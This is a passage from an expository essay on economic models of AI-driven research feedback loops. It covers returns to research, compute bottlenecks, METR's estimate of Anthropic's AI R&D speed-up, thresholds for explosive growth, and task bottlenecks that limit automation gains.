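All but one of these figures are above 1, though most are very uncertain. For image recognition, the range is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is the roughest. It compares a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, although few programmers work on inventing better algorithms.

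The estimates for image recognition and language models are based on how much computing it takes to train a system to a given standard. Forethought argues that these efficiency measures miss two other kinds of progress. Developers can improve a model after its main training, for example by giving it better tools, and new models can do things that earlier ones couldn't. Forethought suggests that each might raise r by up to a factor of two, and its best guess for r is 1 to 4. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they could raise a field's r from a measured 0.8 to well above 1.

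Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how fast progress might accelerate. They average the estimates for three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

The weak point is the λ, since few economists defend a value above 1. If we keep the same r of about 1.39 but set λ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years. With λ at 0.75, it takes about two and a half. The conclusion that progress accelerates doesn't change, since it depends only on r. (A ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once could delay the speed-up further.)

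### Whether computing limits the loop

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. All the estimates in the table come from periods when computing was growing quickly, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on that growth. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing but fairly small ones when they train with little. Forethought similarly argues that each time computers became more powerful, researchers could look for the easy improvements at the new scale, and that a fixed stock of computing would end that supply. It therefore lowers its best guess for r from a range of 1 to 4 to a range of 0.5 to 2.

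Ho and Whitfill suggest a larger correction. They estimate that leading AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing and one third on people. In a standard economic formula, this makes research effort proportional to computing^(2/3) × labour^(1/3). If the number of AI researchers doubles while the computing for experiments stays the same, effort rises by only 26 per cent. The return that determines whether progress accelerates is therefore a third of the measured r. For language models it drops from 1.9 to 0.6, and all their central estimates fall below 1.

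They also estimated r from OpenAI's growth. After the release of ChatGPT, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency improved about threefold. These figures give an r of about 0.96 before the correction and 0.32 after it.

But the correction depends on the formula's assumptions. Spending shares measure the importance of computing only if companies divide their budgets well and markets are competitive. The formula also assumes that labour can replace computing to a fixed, moderate degree. The correction is too large if clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments, and too small if they can't.

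Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing and employees can replace each other in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, so they could estimate how far the companies shifted from people towards computers. They expressed the result as an elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which computing per employee rises when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing.

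The first version of their calculation gives an elasticity of 2.58. Above 1, more AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of computing, and the condition for acceleration is again an r above 1. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Acceleration would then require a negative β, which would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have produced it without any AI.

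The same data can support opposite conclusions because the two versions differ in what they count companies as buying. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest models come to need a hundred times as many calculations. Computing is then ten times cheaper, but a full-sized experiment is ten times more expensive. Companies responded to such changes by spending more on computing relative to staff. In the first version, they bought much more computing because it had become cheap, which suggests that it could replace people. The second version counts full-sized experiments, and companies kept paying for these even as they became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

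The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training its main models. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, using this fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changed. Their staff counts also include people who do no research.

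Researchers may not need full-sized experiments. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power an experiment needs, but this doesn't help if developers use the same algorithms to build larger systems and the experiments have to grow with them. AI researchers could get more out of a fixed amount of computing power if they learned to draw more reliable conclusions from small experiments, but there is little evidence so far on how much more.

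### Efficiency and capability

Most of these models treat an improvement in AI as an increase in the number of AI researchers, so an algorithm that halves the cost of running an AI system doubles that number. But a million copies of a weak system may be unable to do what one good researcher does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing can do on tasks that AI has already mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

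In this model, progress accelerates only if the returns to research exceed 1 for both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes very productive at some tasks, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more and more tasks, but the supply of AI labour doesn't grow, so the same computers have to be spread across all of them.

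Tadepalli estimates the return to research on AI efficiency by comparing efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year with growth in the staff of leading AI companies of about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms of these growth factors, 0.92 ÷ 0.86, gives a return of 1.07. Each doubling of accumulated research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just over the factor of 2 that would keep progress steady.

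The figure of 2.5-fold combines four widely differing estimates. In one, the price of running openly available models that reach a given score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after allowing for better hardware. That estimate alone would give a return of about 1.4. At the other extreme, Gundlach and colleagues tested historical improvements to language models one at a time. They attribute most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefits depend on scale. The remaining improvement is about 9 per cent a year, which would give a return of only 0.1.

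Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software and the rest to computing. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates 60 per cent of the work that people still do. If people were doing half of all the work, one doubling would reduce their share to a fifth. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the threshold.

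Converting time horizons to research tasks involves a big assumption. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have clear goals, so an AI system could master long ones without being able to choose a good research question. AI companies may have better data. Anthropic has sorted its model development into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it publishes only the totals.

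To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different plausible values for the inputs:

| | Baseline | Range covering 95% of simulations | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

Progress accelerates in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, but that share depends on the ranges he chose, and he warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result that efficiency is the weaker link is more reliable, since efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved slowest, but did in 85 per cent of those in the fifth where it improved fastest.

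However, experiments in this model don't need any computing, and research effort counts only people, so the efficiency figure is on the high side. If effort included computing and grew about 3.2-fold a year, the rate implied by Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, the return for efficiency would be about 0.8 instead of 1.07. With a fixed stock of computing, the return would be lower still. Tadepalli also counts AI becoming much better than people at choosing what to study only as a gain in efficiency, which could make the estimate too low.

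### What has happened at Anthropic

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research, so there is some direct evidence. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Code is only part of research, though, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic's broader measure weights categories of research and development by the staff time spent on them. By that measure, AI did 1 per cent of the work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

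The second figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on ratings from its own models. It also doesn't translate directly into faster progress. If AI simply took over 26 per cent of the work, the same staff could get about 1.35 times as much done. The effect could be larger, because people also use AI on tasks they lead themselves, or smaller, if they spend a lot of time checking its work.

Public tests can't settle how much AI helps either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that these tests measure what models can do, but not how much the models speed up the development of new ones. Measuring that speedup requires information from inside the companies.

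According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on test results, computing, staff and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

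The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many tests into one score. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If models from all developers are included, the figure drops to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

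METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it by about 80 per cent. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the change, though it thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. METR also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller on open-ended work.

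Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Even the full evidence might not have settled the question, since METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

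Anthropic's earlier figures were close to METR's. In August the company said in a public document that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it allowed that the true figure might be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

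### Why a faster pace does not show that r is above 1

METR's findings are good evidence that AI already adds substantial research effort. They are much weaker evidence about the value of r, because extra effort speeds up progress whatever r is.

Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress at two laboratories and from then on does all their research, while neither laboratory buys any more computers. λ is 1 at both, but r is 0.7 at the first and 1.3 at the second. After the doubling, progress at the first laboratory slows, returning to its old pace by the time A has risen fivefold. Progress at the second speeds up, and its pace doubles again by the time A has risen 20-fold. Because the initial doubling is the same at both, an observer can tell the laboratories apart only by seeing whether progress then slows or speeds up.

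At a real company, staff and computing also keep growing. Anthropic could speed up year after year with an r below 1 if it added people and computers quickly enough, or if AI kept taking over more tasks. METR's finding about computing rules out one explanation for the speed-up, but it doesn't show how fast Anthropic would progress if its computing stopped growing, the case the closed-loop equation describes.

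METR's result also compares only two periods, so the rise in pace could be a single jump or the start of a long acceleration. And a pace that doubles on one index may not double on another, because the size of a point on such a scale is partly a matter of convention.

Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI are still below the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close to it. To estimate r properly, they would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. They want governments to consider making companies report these figures. Ord suggests companies also report how long each round of improvement takes.

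Even good measurements would describe only the range of technology they cover. Ord shows that we can't tell from returns over a limited period whether growth will explode unless we assume a particular equation for what follows. Forethought expects r to fall eventually as software approaches the best that a given computer can run, but nobody knows how far away that limit is. An r of 1.3 today could drop below 1 after three more doublings or after thirty.

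## How progress in one field speeds up others

A feedback loop confined to AI software depends on r, which may be only just above 1, or below it if researchers run short of computing power. But AI can also help engineers design better chips, which can run more AI. It can help companies make things to sell, and they can spend the proceeds on more computers. Loops like these might produce an acceleration that no single field could alone.

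In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the economy as an "innovation network", in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. They use the model to work out when automating AI research would produce explosive growth, meaning super-exponential growth.

### Two fields that help each other

Suppose a fixed number of engineers work on two technologies, A₁ and A₂. Ideas get harder to find in both fields, but progress in each also makes research in the other more productive:

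growth rate of A₁ = θ₁ × A₁^(−β₁) × A₂^(s₁)

growth rate of A₂ = θ₂ × A₂^(−β₂) × A₁^(s₂)

The exponent s₁ is the spillover that the first field receives, the percentage by which its research productivity rises when A₂ rises by 1 per cent. The first field speeds up if s₁ times the growth of A₂ exceeds β₁ times the growth of A₁. The second speeds up if s₂ times the growth of A₁ exceeds β₂ times the growth of A₂. Multiplying the two inequalities together cancels the growth rates, so both fields can keep accelerating only if

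s₁ × s₂ > β₁ × β₂

If both βs are 1, then without spillovers, doubling a field's technology halves its growth rate. With spillovers of 1.2 in both directions, doubling both technologies raises both growth rates by about 15 per cent. With spillovers of 0.8, it lowers them by about 13 per cent.

Each field has to help the other. Computers have helped astronomers enormously, but if astronomy did nothing for computer design, one spillover would be zero, and so would the product of the two.

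When AI does research, it creates spillovers of this kind. The supply of AI labour depends on both the efficiency of the software and the power of the chips, so an improvement in either gives both fields more AI researchers. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, β is 1 for software and 0.2 for chips, and AI does 60 per cent of the tasks in software research and 10 per cent in chip research. Neither field would accelerate alone, because AI's share of the work is smaller than β in each. The loop within each field lowers its effective β by AI's share, to 0.4 for software and 0.1 for chips. The spillovers between the fields are 0.6 and 0.1. Their product, 0.06, is larger than the product of the effective βs, 0.04, so the two fields accelerate together.

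### When higher output pays for research

In the other feedback loop, better technology raises output, and a richer economy can buy more machines and pay for more research. In an earlier presentation, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues show why this loop has not made growth explode in ordinary economies.

Doubling the number of machines and buildings raises output by only about 32 per cent, because the same workers have to operate them. Investment therefore has diminishing returns, much as research does, and its difficulty in the two-field rule is 0.6. The presentation uses a difficulty (β) of 3.4 for technology, so the product of the two difficulties is about 2. Technology raises output one for one, but extra equipment does little for research, with an exponent of 0.1. The product of the spillovers is therefore 0.1, about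 a twentieth of the 2 needed for an explosion.

AI could strengthen this loop because spending could increase the world's supply of researchers as well as equipment. A company that doubled its revenue today could hire more engineers, but mostly from other employers. If AI could do engineers' work, the company could add capacity by buying more chips.

### Adding up the loops

Davidson and colleagues combine these effects in a single condition. Growth is explosive if

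f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α) × β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI has taken over from people:

- f_Y is the share in production, which includes services.
- f_S is the share in research on AI software.
- f_H is the share in research on computer hardware, mainly chips.
- f_A is the share in all other research, which raises the general level of technology.

β_S, β_H and β_A are the idea difficulties in the three kinds of research, with λ set to 1. The share of income that goes to the owners of machines and buildings is α, so 1 − α is labour's share.

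We can derive the condition by supposing that the supply of AI labour grows by 1 per cent. Software research effort rises by f_S per cent, which eventually improves software by f_S/β_S per cent. Chips improve by f_H/β_H per cent in the same way. Output also rises, because AI does more production work and general technology improves. If companies spend a constant share of output on chips, the number of chips rises with it.

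The contribution from general research has to be divided by labour's share because growth in output also pays for more ordinary machines. With a labour share of 0.6, a 1 per cent improvement in general technology raises output by 1 per cent at first. The extra machines add another 0.4 per cent, the machines bought with that gain add 0.16 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 1.67 per cent. (Production needs no such adjustment. Labour's share reduces AI's direct effect on output by exactly as much as the extra machines increase it.)

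Better software, better chips and more chips all increase the supply of AI labour. If the original 1 per cent brings back more than 1 per cent, the next round is larger still and growth accelerates. If it brings back less, the effect dies away. The table uses a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for general research:

| Where AI does the work | Multiplier | Return on 1% more AI labour if AI does 10% of tasks | Return if AI does 20% of tasks |
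|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Software research | 1 | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Chip research | 5 | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| General research | 0.54 | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Total | 7.54 | 0.75% | 1.51% |

If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, growth becomes explosive once that share passes 1 ÷ 7.54, or about 13 per cent. This matches the benchmark that the researchers give in a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. (One of them, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.)

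Below the threshold, each extra percentage point of automation has a larger effect than the last. An initial 1 per cent rise in AI labour eventually grows to about 1.4 per cent if AI does 4 per cent of tasks, 2.5 per cent if it does 8 per cent, and 10 per cent if it does 12 per cent. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

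### How much depends on chips

Chip research provides two thirds of the total in the table. Without software and chip research, the threshold would be about 65 per cent. Adding only software would lower it to 39 per cent, and adding chips as well brings it down to 13 per cent. The β for software hardly affects the threshold when automation is equal everywhere. The 2025 presentation gives estimates of r from about 0.8, for the chess program Stockfish, to 1.3, for other software, and the threshold stays between 13 and 14 per cent across that range.

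According to the column, automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the impact of automating one in the production of final goods. In the condition above, it has five times the impact of automating a production task and about nine times that of automating a general research task. Either way, the conclusion depends heavily on the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for chips.

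The other counts of chip research by Bloom and colleagues, in which research productivity fell by between 4.8 and 13.6 per cent a year, imply other values of β_H. The table recalculates the threshold with these and with two much higher values:

| Basis for the chip estimate | β_H | Automation needed if equal everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest count of chip research | 0.14 | 10% |
| Rounded main estimate | 0.2 | 13% |
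| Broadest count | 0.22 | 14% |
| Intel alone | 0.39 | 20% |
| Typical listed company, judged by sales | 1.1 | 29% |
| American economy as a whole | 3.1 | 35% |

The Intel figure overstates how fast the industry's research effort grew. But the main estimate could be too low if much of the improvement came from progress in optics, materials and software. If outside progress had raised research productivity by 6.8 per cent a year, the same rate at which the industry's own research effort grew, β_H would be about 0.39, and automating chip research would achieve half as much as the main estimate implies. AI might make up some of the difference by also speeding up those other fields, depending on how quickly they respond to research.

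The result also depends on how technology is measured. The β of 0.2 is for the number of transistors on a chip, but the condition depends on how much AI work a given sum spent on chips can buy. If that amount rose only with the square root of the transistor count, the multiplier for chip research would fall from 5 to 2.5 and the threshold would rise to about 20 per cent.

More recent data come closer to measuring what the condition requires. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar, after inflation, rose by about 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025. But β_H also depends on how quickly research grew. If research on AI chips grew by 20 per cent a year, β_H would be about 0.46 and the threshold about 21 per cent. The data cover only three years, during which spending on AI chips was unusually high.

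All these thresholds also depend on the idea production function, and, as Erdil and colleagues argue, the Bloom team's data don't test it. Research has very likely contributed to better chips, but that doesn't justify much confidence in a multiplier of exactly 5 or a threshold of exactly 13 per cent.

Even so, the threshold stays well below full automation in every row of the table. If the rest of the model is right, a much less favourable estimate for chips would delay explosive growth but not rule it out.

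### Automating some fields before others

AI is unlikely to take over the same share of work everywhere at once. Growth becomes explosive if the contributions from automating different kinds of work add up to more than 1. Automating just over 20 per cent of chip research tasks would be enough on its own. Fully automating general research would contribute only 0.54. Fully automating either software research or production would contribute exactly 1, so a small contribution from elsewhere would push the total past the threshold.

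The result for production agrees with Trammell and Korinek's review of the economics of full automation. They conclude that automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate, because machines could then build more machines without waiting for more workers. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026 suggests how far away the threshold might be. If 26 per cent of all AI software research were automated and nothing else, the total would be 0.26. To bring the total to 1, AI would also have to do about 11 per cent of the tasks in production, chip research and general research. But humans still supervised the work that AI led at Anthropic, and one leading company is a poor guide to the whole field.

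Davidson and colleagues also simulate full automation of software research with 5 per cent automation elsewhere. The total is about 1.33, so growth is explosive, and simulated output reaches infinity within six years.

The stock of computing grows in this scenario, so a shortage of computing might not stop a software loop. With a fixed stock, Ho and Whitfill's correction lowers the return for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6. Under the condition, however, each 1 per cent improvement in software would eventually add about 0.49 per cent to the stock of computing, through better chips and higher output. By Ho and Whitfill's formula, research effort would then rise by about 0.82 per cent, 0.49 from the extra computing and 0.33 from the more efficient software. At the r of 1.9 measured for language models, software would improve by another 1.6 per cent, and the acceleration would continue.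 At the r of 0.8 for computer chess, it would improve by only 0.7 per cent and the acceleration would fail.

A feedback loop that would otherwise stop for lack of computing power might continue if AI also helped to expand the supply. It would probably run more slowly, though, because companies can copy new software at once but have to manufacture new chips.

### Why the condition gives no date

The condition shows whether growth would accelerate, but not when the acceleration would become noticeable. Suppose each doubling of technology raises its growth rate by 7 per cent, which meets the condition for explosive growth. If technology starts out growing by 2 per cent a year, its growth rate reaches only 2.5 per cent after a century, and technology becomes infinite in the equation after about 500 years. If it starts out growing by 50 per cent a year, it becomes infinite after 20 years.

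Davidson and colleagues accept that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach infinite output. The six-year simulation is much faster partly because it starts from recent trends in AI. They report that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012.

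Computing has grown partly because companies have spent a rising share of the economy's output on chips. The condition assumes a constant share, and the share can't rise forever. Once it levels off, the economy would have to grow much faster, or chips improve much faster, for computing to keep growing at its present pace. The simulation assumes that AI helps with both.

The condition also assumes that extra work on AI's tasks can fairly easily make up for limited work on people's tasks. In the researchers' formula, effective labour is people's labour raised to the power 1 − f, multiplied by AI labour raised to the power f. If AI does 13 per cent of the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour raises effective labour about 1.8-fold, and a million times as much raises it about sixfold. Effective labour can keep rising without limit, even though people still do 87 per cent of the tasks. The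 assumption is generous because abundant AI may be of little use until people finish the tasks that only they can do. Davidson and colleagues find that growth could still be explosive with such bottlenecks, provided that AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

The values of β also have to stay the same as technology advances. If chips approach a physical limit, β_H will rise and the largest multiplier will shrink. A threshold calculated from the past fifty years of chip research might then no longer apply by the time AI does 13 per cent of the work.

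### Why electricity did not set off the same loop

Electricity also had spillovers and an economic loop, much as in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, but people still did the research. Electric motors may have raised f_Y somewhat by replacing some physical labour, but they left the condition's three research terms at essentially zero.

Spillovers between human researchers might have caused acceleration by themselves if they had been strong enough, but the economy-wide estimates of β suggest they were not. Two fields might each have a β of 1 and a spillover of 0.8 from the other. If both advance at the same pace, a statistician who treated them as a single field would measure a β of 0.2, because the spillovers offset most of the difficulty. Similarly, the β of about 3 for the American economy already includes most of the help its industries gave one another, and would presumably have been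 higher without it.

We can therefore learn little from the electrical age about how strong the loops in Davidson and colleagues' model would be, because those loops depend on technology that adds to the supply of research labour.

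## The slow steps that hold research back

In deriving their threshold of 13 per cent, Davidson and colleagues assume that plenty of AI work on some tasks can make up for scarce human work on the rest. But a laboratory with a million AI statisticians and one technician would soon run out of data to analyse.

In the 2019 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model research as a set of tasks that are all necessary, some of which machines can do. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Overall growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

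### A ceiling on the speed-up

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. When σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like wheels and frames in bicycles, where extra wheels are useless without extra frames. When σ is 1, as in Davidson and colleagues' formula, enough work on one task can make up for almost any shortage elsewhere. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra work on one task helps only up to a limit.

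Let α now stand for the share of research tasks that AI does. (In the condition for explosive growth it stood for the income share of machine owners.) If AI does its tasks in unlimited amounts and the people who used to do them move to the rest, research effort can rise at most by a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Suppose α is 0.9. People now work on only a tenth of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. If σ is 0, research goes only as fast as these tasks allow, which is ten times the old speed. If σ is 0.5, the unlimited work on AI's tasks contributes another factor of ten, and the ceiling is 100 times the old speed.

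| Share of tasks that AI does | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.15 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times |

The last column uses the value that Tadepalli chose for AI research. At σ of 1 or more there is no ceiling at all.

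The value of σ can therefore determine whether a forecast could come true. With λ at 0.75, making a century of progress in a decade would take about 1,100 times the original research effort. AI that did 90 per cent of research tasks could not supply that much at any value of σ in the table, however many copies ran. AI that did 99 per cent could do so only if σ were above about 0.35.

A ceiling on AI's share of research tasks also stops the feedback loops. If that share stays fixed, better and cheaper AI eventually adds almost nothing, and research effort grows only as fast as the number of people doing the remaining tasks. Aghion and colleagues show that a one-off rise in automation then raises the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate, unless β is 0. The microscope also raised the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

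Growth can stay higher if automation keeps spreading. Suppose AI takes over 5 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, and people concentrate on those left. At σ of 0.5, the ceiling rises by about 10 per cent a year. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, technology would then grow by about 3.2 per cent a year with a constant number of human researchers. That rate is well above the usual 1.25 per cent, but constant. Growth would keep accelerating only if AI took over the remaining tasks at an ever faster rate or automated all of them.

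### One field worked through

Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the chapter, later applied the idea to single fields in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He asks what share of a field's tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A laboratory in his model has a fixed budget and can move money to other tasks as AI makes some cheaper. The ceiling has the same form as before, but uses the share of spending instead of the share of tasks.

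Spending is easier to observe than tasks. About two thirds of research spending in rich countries pays for labour, and the other third pays for equipment, buildings and materials. With σ at 0.5, research would go 2.25 times as fast if that third became infinitely productive. If AI could replace only half of that third, because the rest went on items such as particle accelerators and laboratory buildings, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

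Consider the search for a cancer drug. Scientists identify a mutation that drives the cancer and work out the shape and behaviour of the protein involved. They look for a compound that disrupts it, then test that compound in cells, animals and people. Suppose that a project spends 5 per cent of its budget on finding the protein's shape, 25 per cent on other thinking and computing, and 70 per cent on experiments and trials. (These shares are invented, but the calculation follows Benjamin Jones's model with σ at 0.5.)

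- If AlphaFold makes the protein's shape free, research speeds up by about 11 per cent.
- If AI makes all the thinking and computing free, research goes about twice as fast.
- For research to go ten times as fast, AI would also have to take over more than half of the spending on experiments and trials.

The same example illustrates what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called the "marginal returns to intelligence". If AI became ten times as productive at the thinking and computing, the project would go 1.6 times as fast. If AI became a hundred times as productive, the project would go 1.9 times as fast, and no further improvement could raise that figure much past 2. Beyond that point, a smarter AI would help mainly if it could do more kinds of work.

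These initial speed-ups fade as ideas get harder to find. With β at 3.1, making research 1.44 times as effective would eventually leave the level of technology only about 12 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

Benjamin Jones takes his σ of 0.5 from his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Tasks appeared to be complements (σ below 1) in every field, and the median σ was 0.5. But the study compared research teams with different members and didn't examine what happens when a machine becomes a thousand times better at one task, so applying the estimate to AI is a guess.

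He also argues from experience with earlier tools. In a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), he points out that a computer can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, while an economist working by hand would need a lifetime. He doubts that economics now advances ten times as fast. His doubt is plausible, but nobody measures the pace of economics, and economists could have moved on to harder questions, which would hide part of the benefit.

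In the talk he says that making half the tasks in cancer research instant and free would only double the rate of discovery. The table gives a fourfold ceiling for the same σ because it includes the gain from moving people to the tasks that remain, while his example keeps everyone in the same job. So a forecast depends on both σ and whether researchers can change jobs, which may be hard, since a chemist who no longer has to design molecules may not be much help in running a hospital trial.

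Some models of science have weaker bottlenecks. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing things to test and testing them. They multiply the productivity of the four stages, so a tenfold improvement in design makes science ten times as productive even if testing stays the same. They expect AI to help most where data are plentiful, as in much of biology, and they assume human judgement will still be needed for at least some tasks over the next decade or so.

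Experiments could narrow the range. Benjamin Jones suggests dividing a research problem into tasks, changing how well each task is done and measuring the effect on the final result. Ordinary AI tests can't show that effect because they usually report the average share of correct answers, and a few failures can ruin the whole result even when the average is high. A rocket with 2 per cent of its parts missing won't fly, although 98 per cent would be a very good exam score.

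### What past automation suggests

The rest of the economy may have bottlenecks too. Faster progress in software would then raise living standards only a little if construction and care of the elderly improved as slowly as before. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure how much these bottlenecks matter, with σ at 0.3.

Computers offer some support for a low σ. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a rising share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

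Jones and Tonetti traced automation since 1950 by asking a ChatGPT research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. For American private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Using productivity data, they then estimated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs.

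If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of total factor productivity growth since then would not have happened. On this account, growth came mainly from using fast-improving machines for more and more tasks. The paper calls its own measure of automation "heroic", and the estimates depend heavily on it. If tasks were automated only half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the estimated gap between machines and people could be as small as 0.1 points a year.

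They also calculate what would happen if AI did some of today's work with infinite productivity. For all the tasks that software now does, which make up about 2 per cent of GDP, the gain would be less than 1 per cent of GDP. For all cognitive work, which they estimate at a third of GDP, it would be just under 20 per cent. These figures are for a case in which the freed workers and other resources don't move to the remaining tasks. If they did move, and were just as productive there, the gain from cognitive work could be about 80 per cent.

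Finally, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. They set β at 3 and compare two futures:

| | Machines improve as in private business since 1950 | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, per year | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth, per year | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
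| What happens by 2060 | Income per person is 13% above its old trend | Income becomes infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

Growth accelerates in both scenarios, but in the slower one almost nobody would notice for decades. If 3 per cent of tasks always needed people, growth would eventually fall to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people get better at their work in the model. But for the first 75 years of the slower scenario, this economy looks the same as one that will eventually automate everything. We therefore can't tell from present growth figures which path we are on.

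The second scenario starts in 2020 with growth about twice as fast as the real economy's. It shows what would follow if automation everywhere sped up to the pace of the computer industry, but the model doesn't predict whether AI will cause that.

### Mathematics, medicine and software

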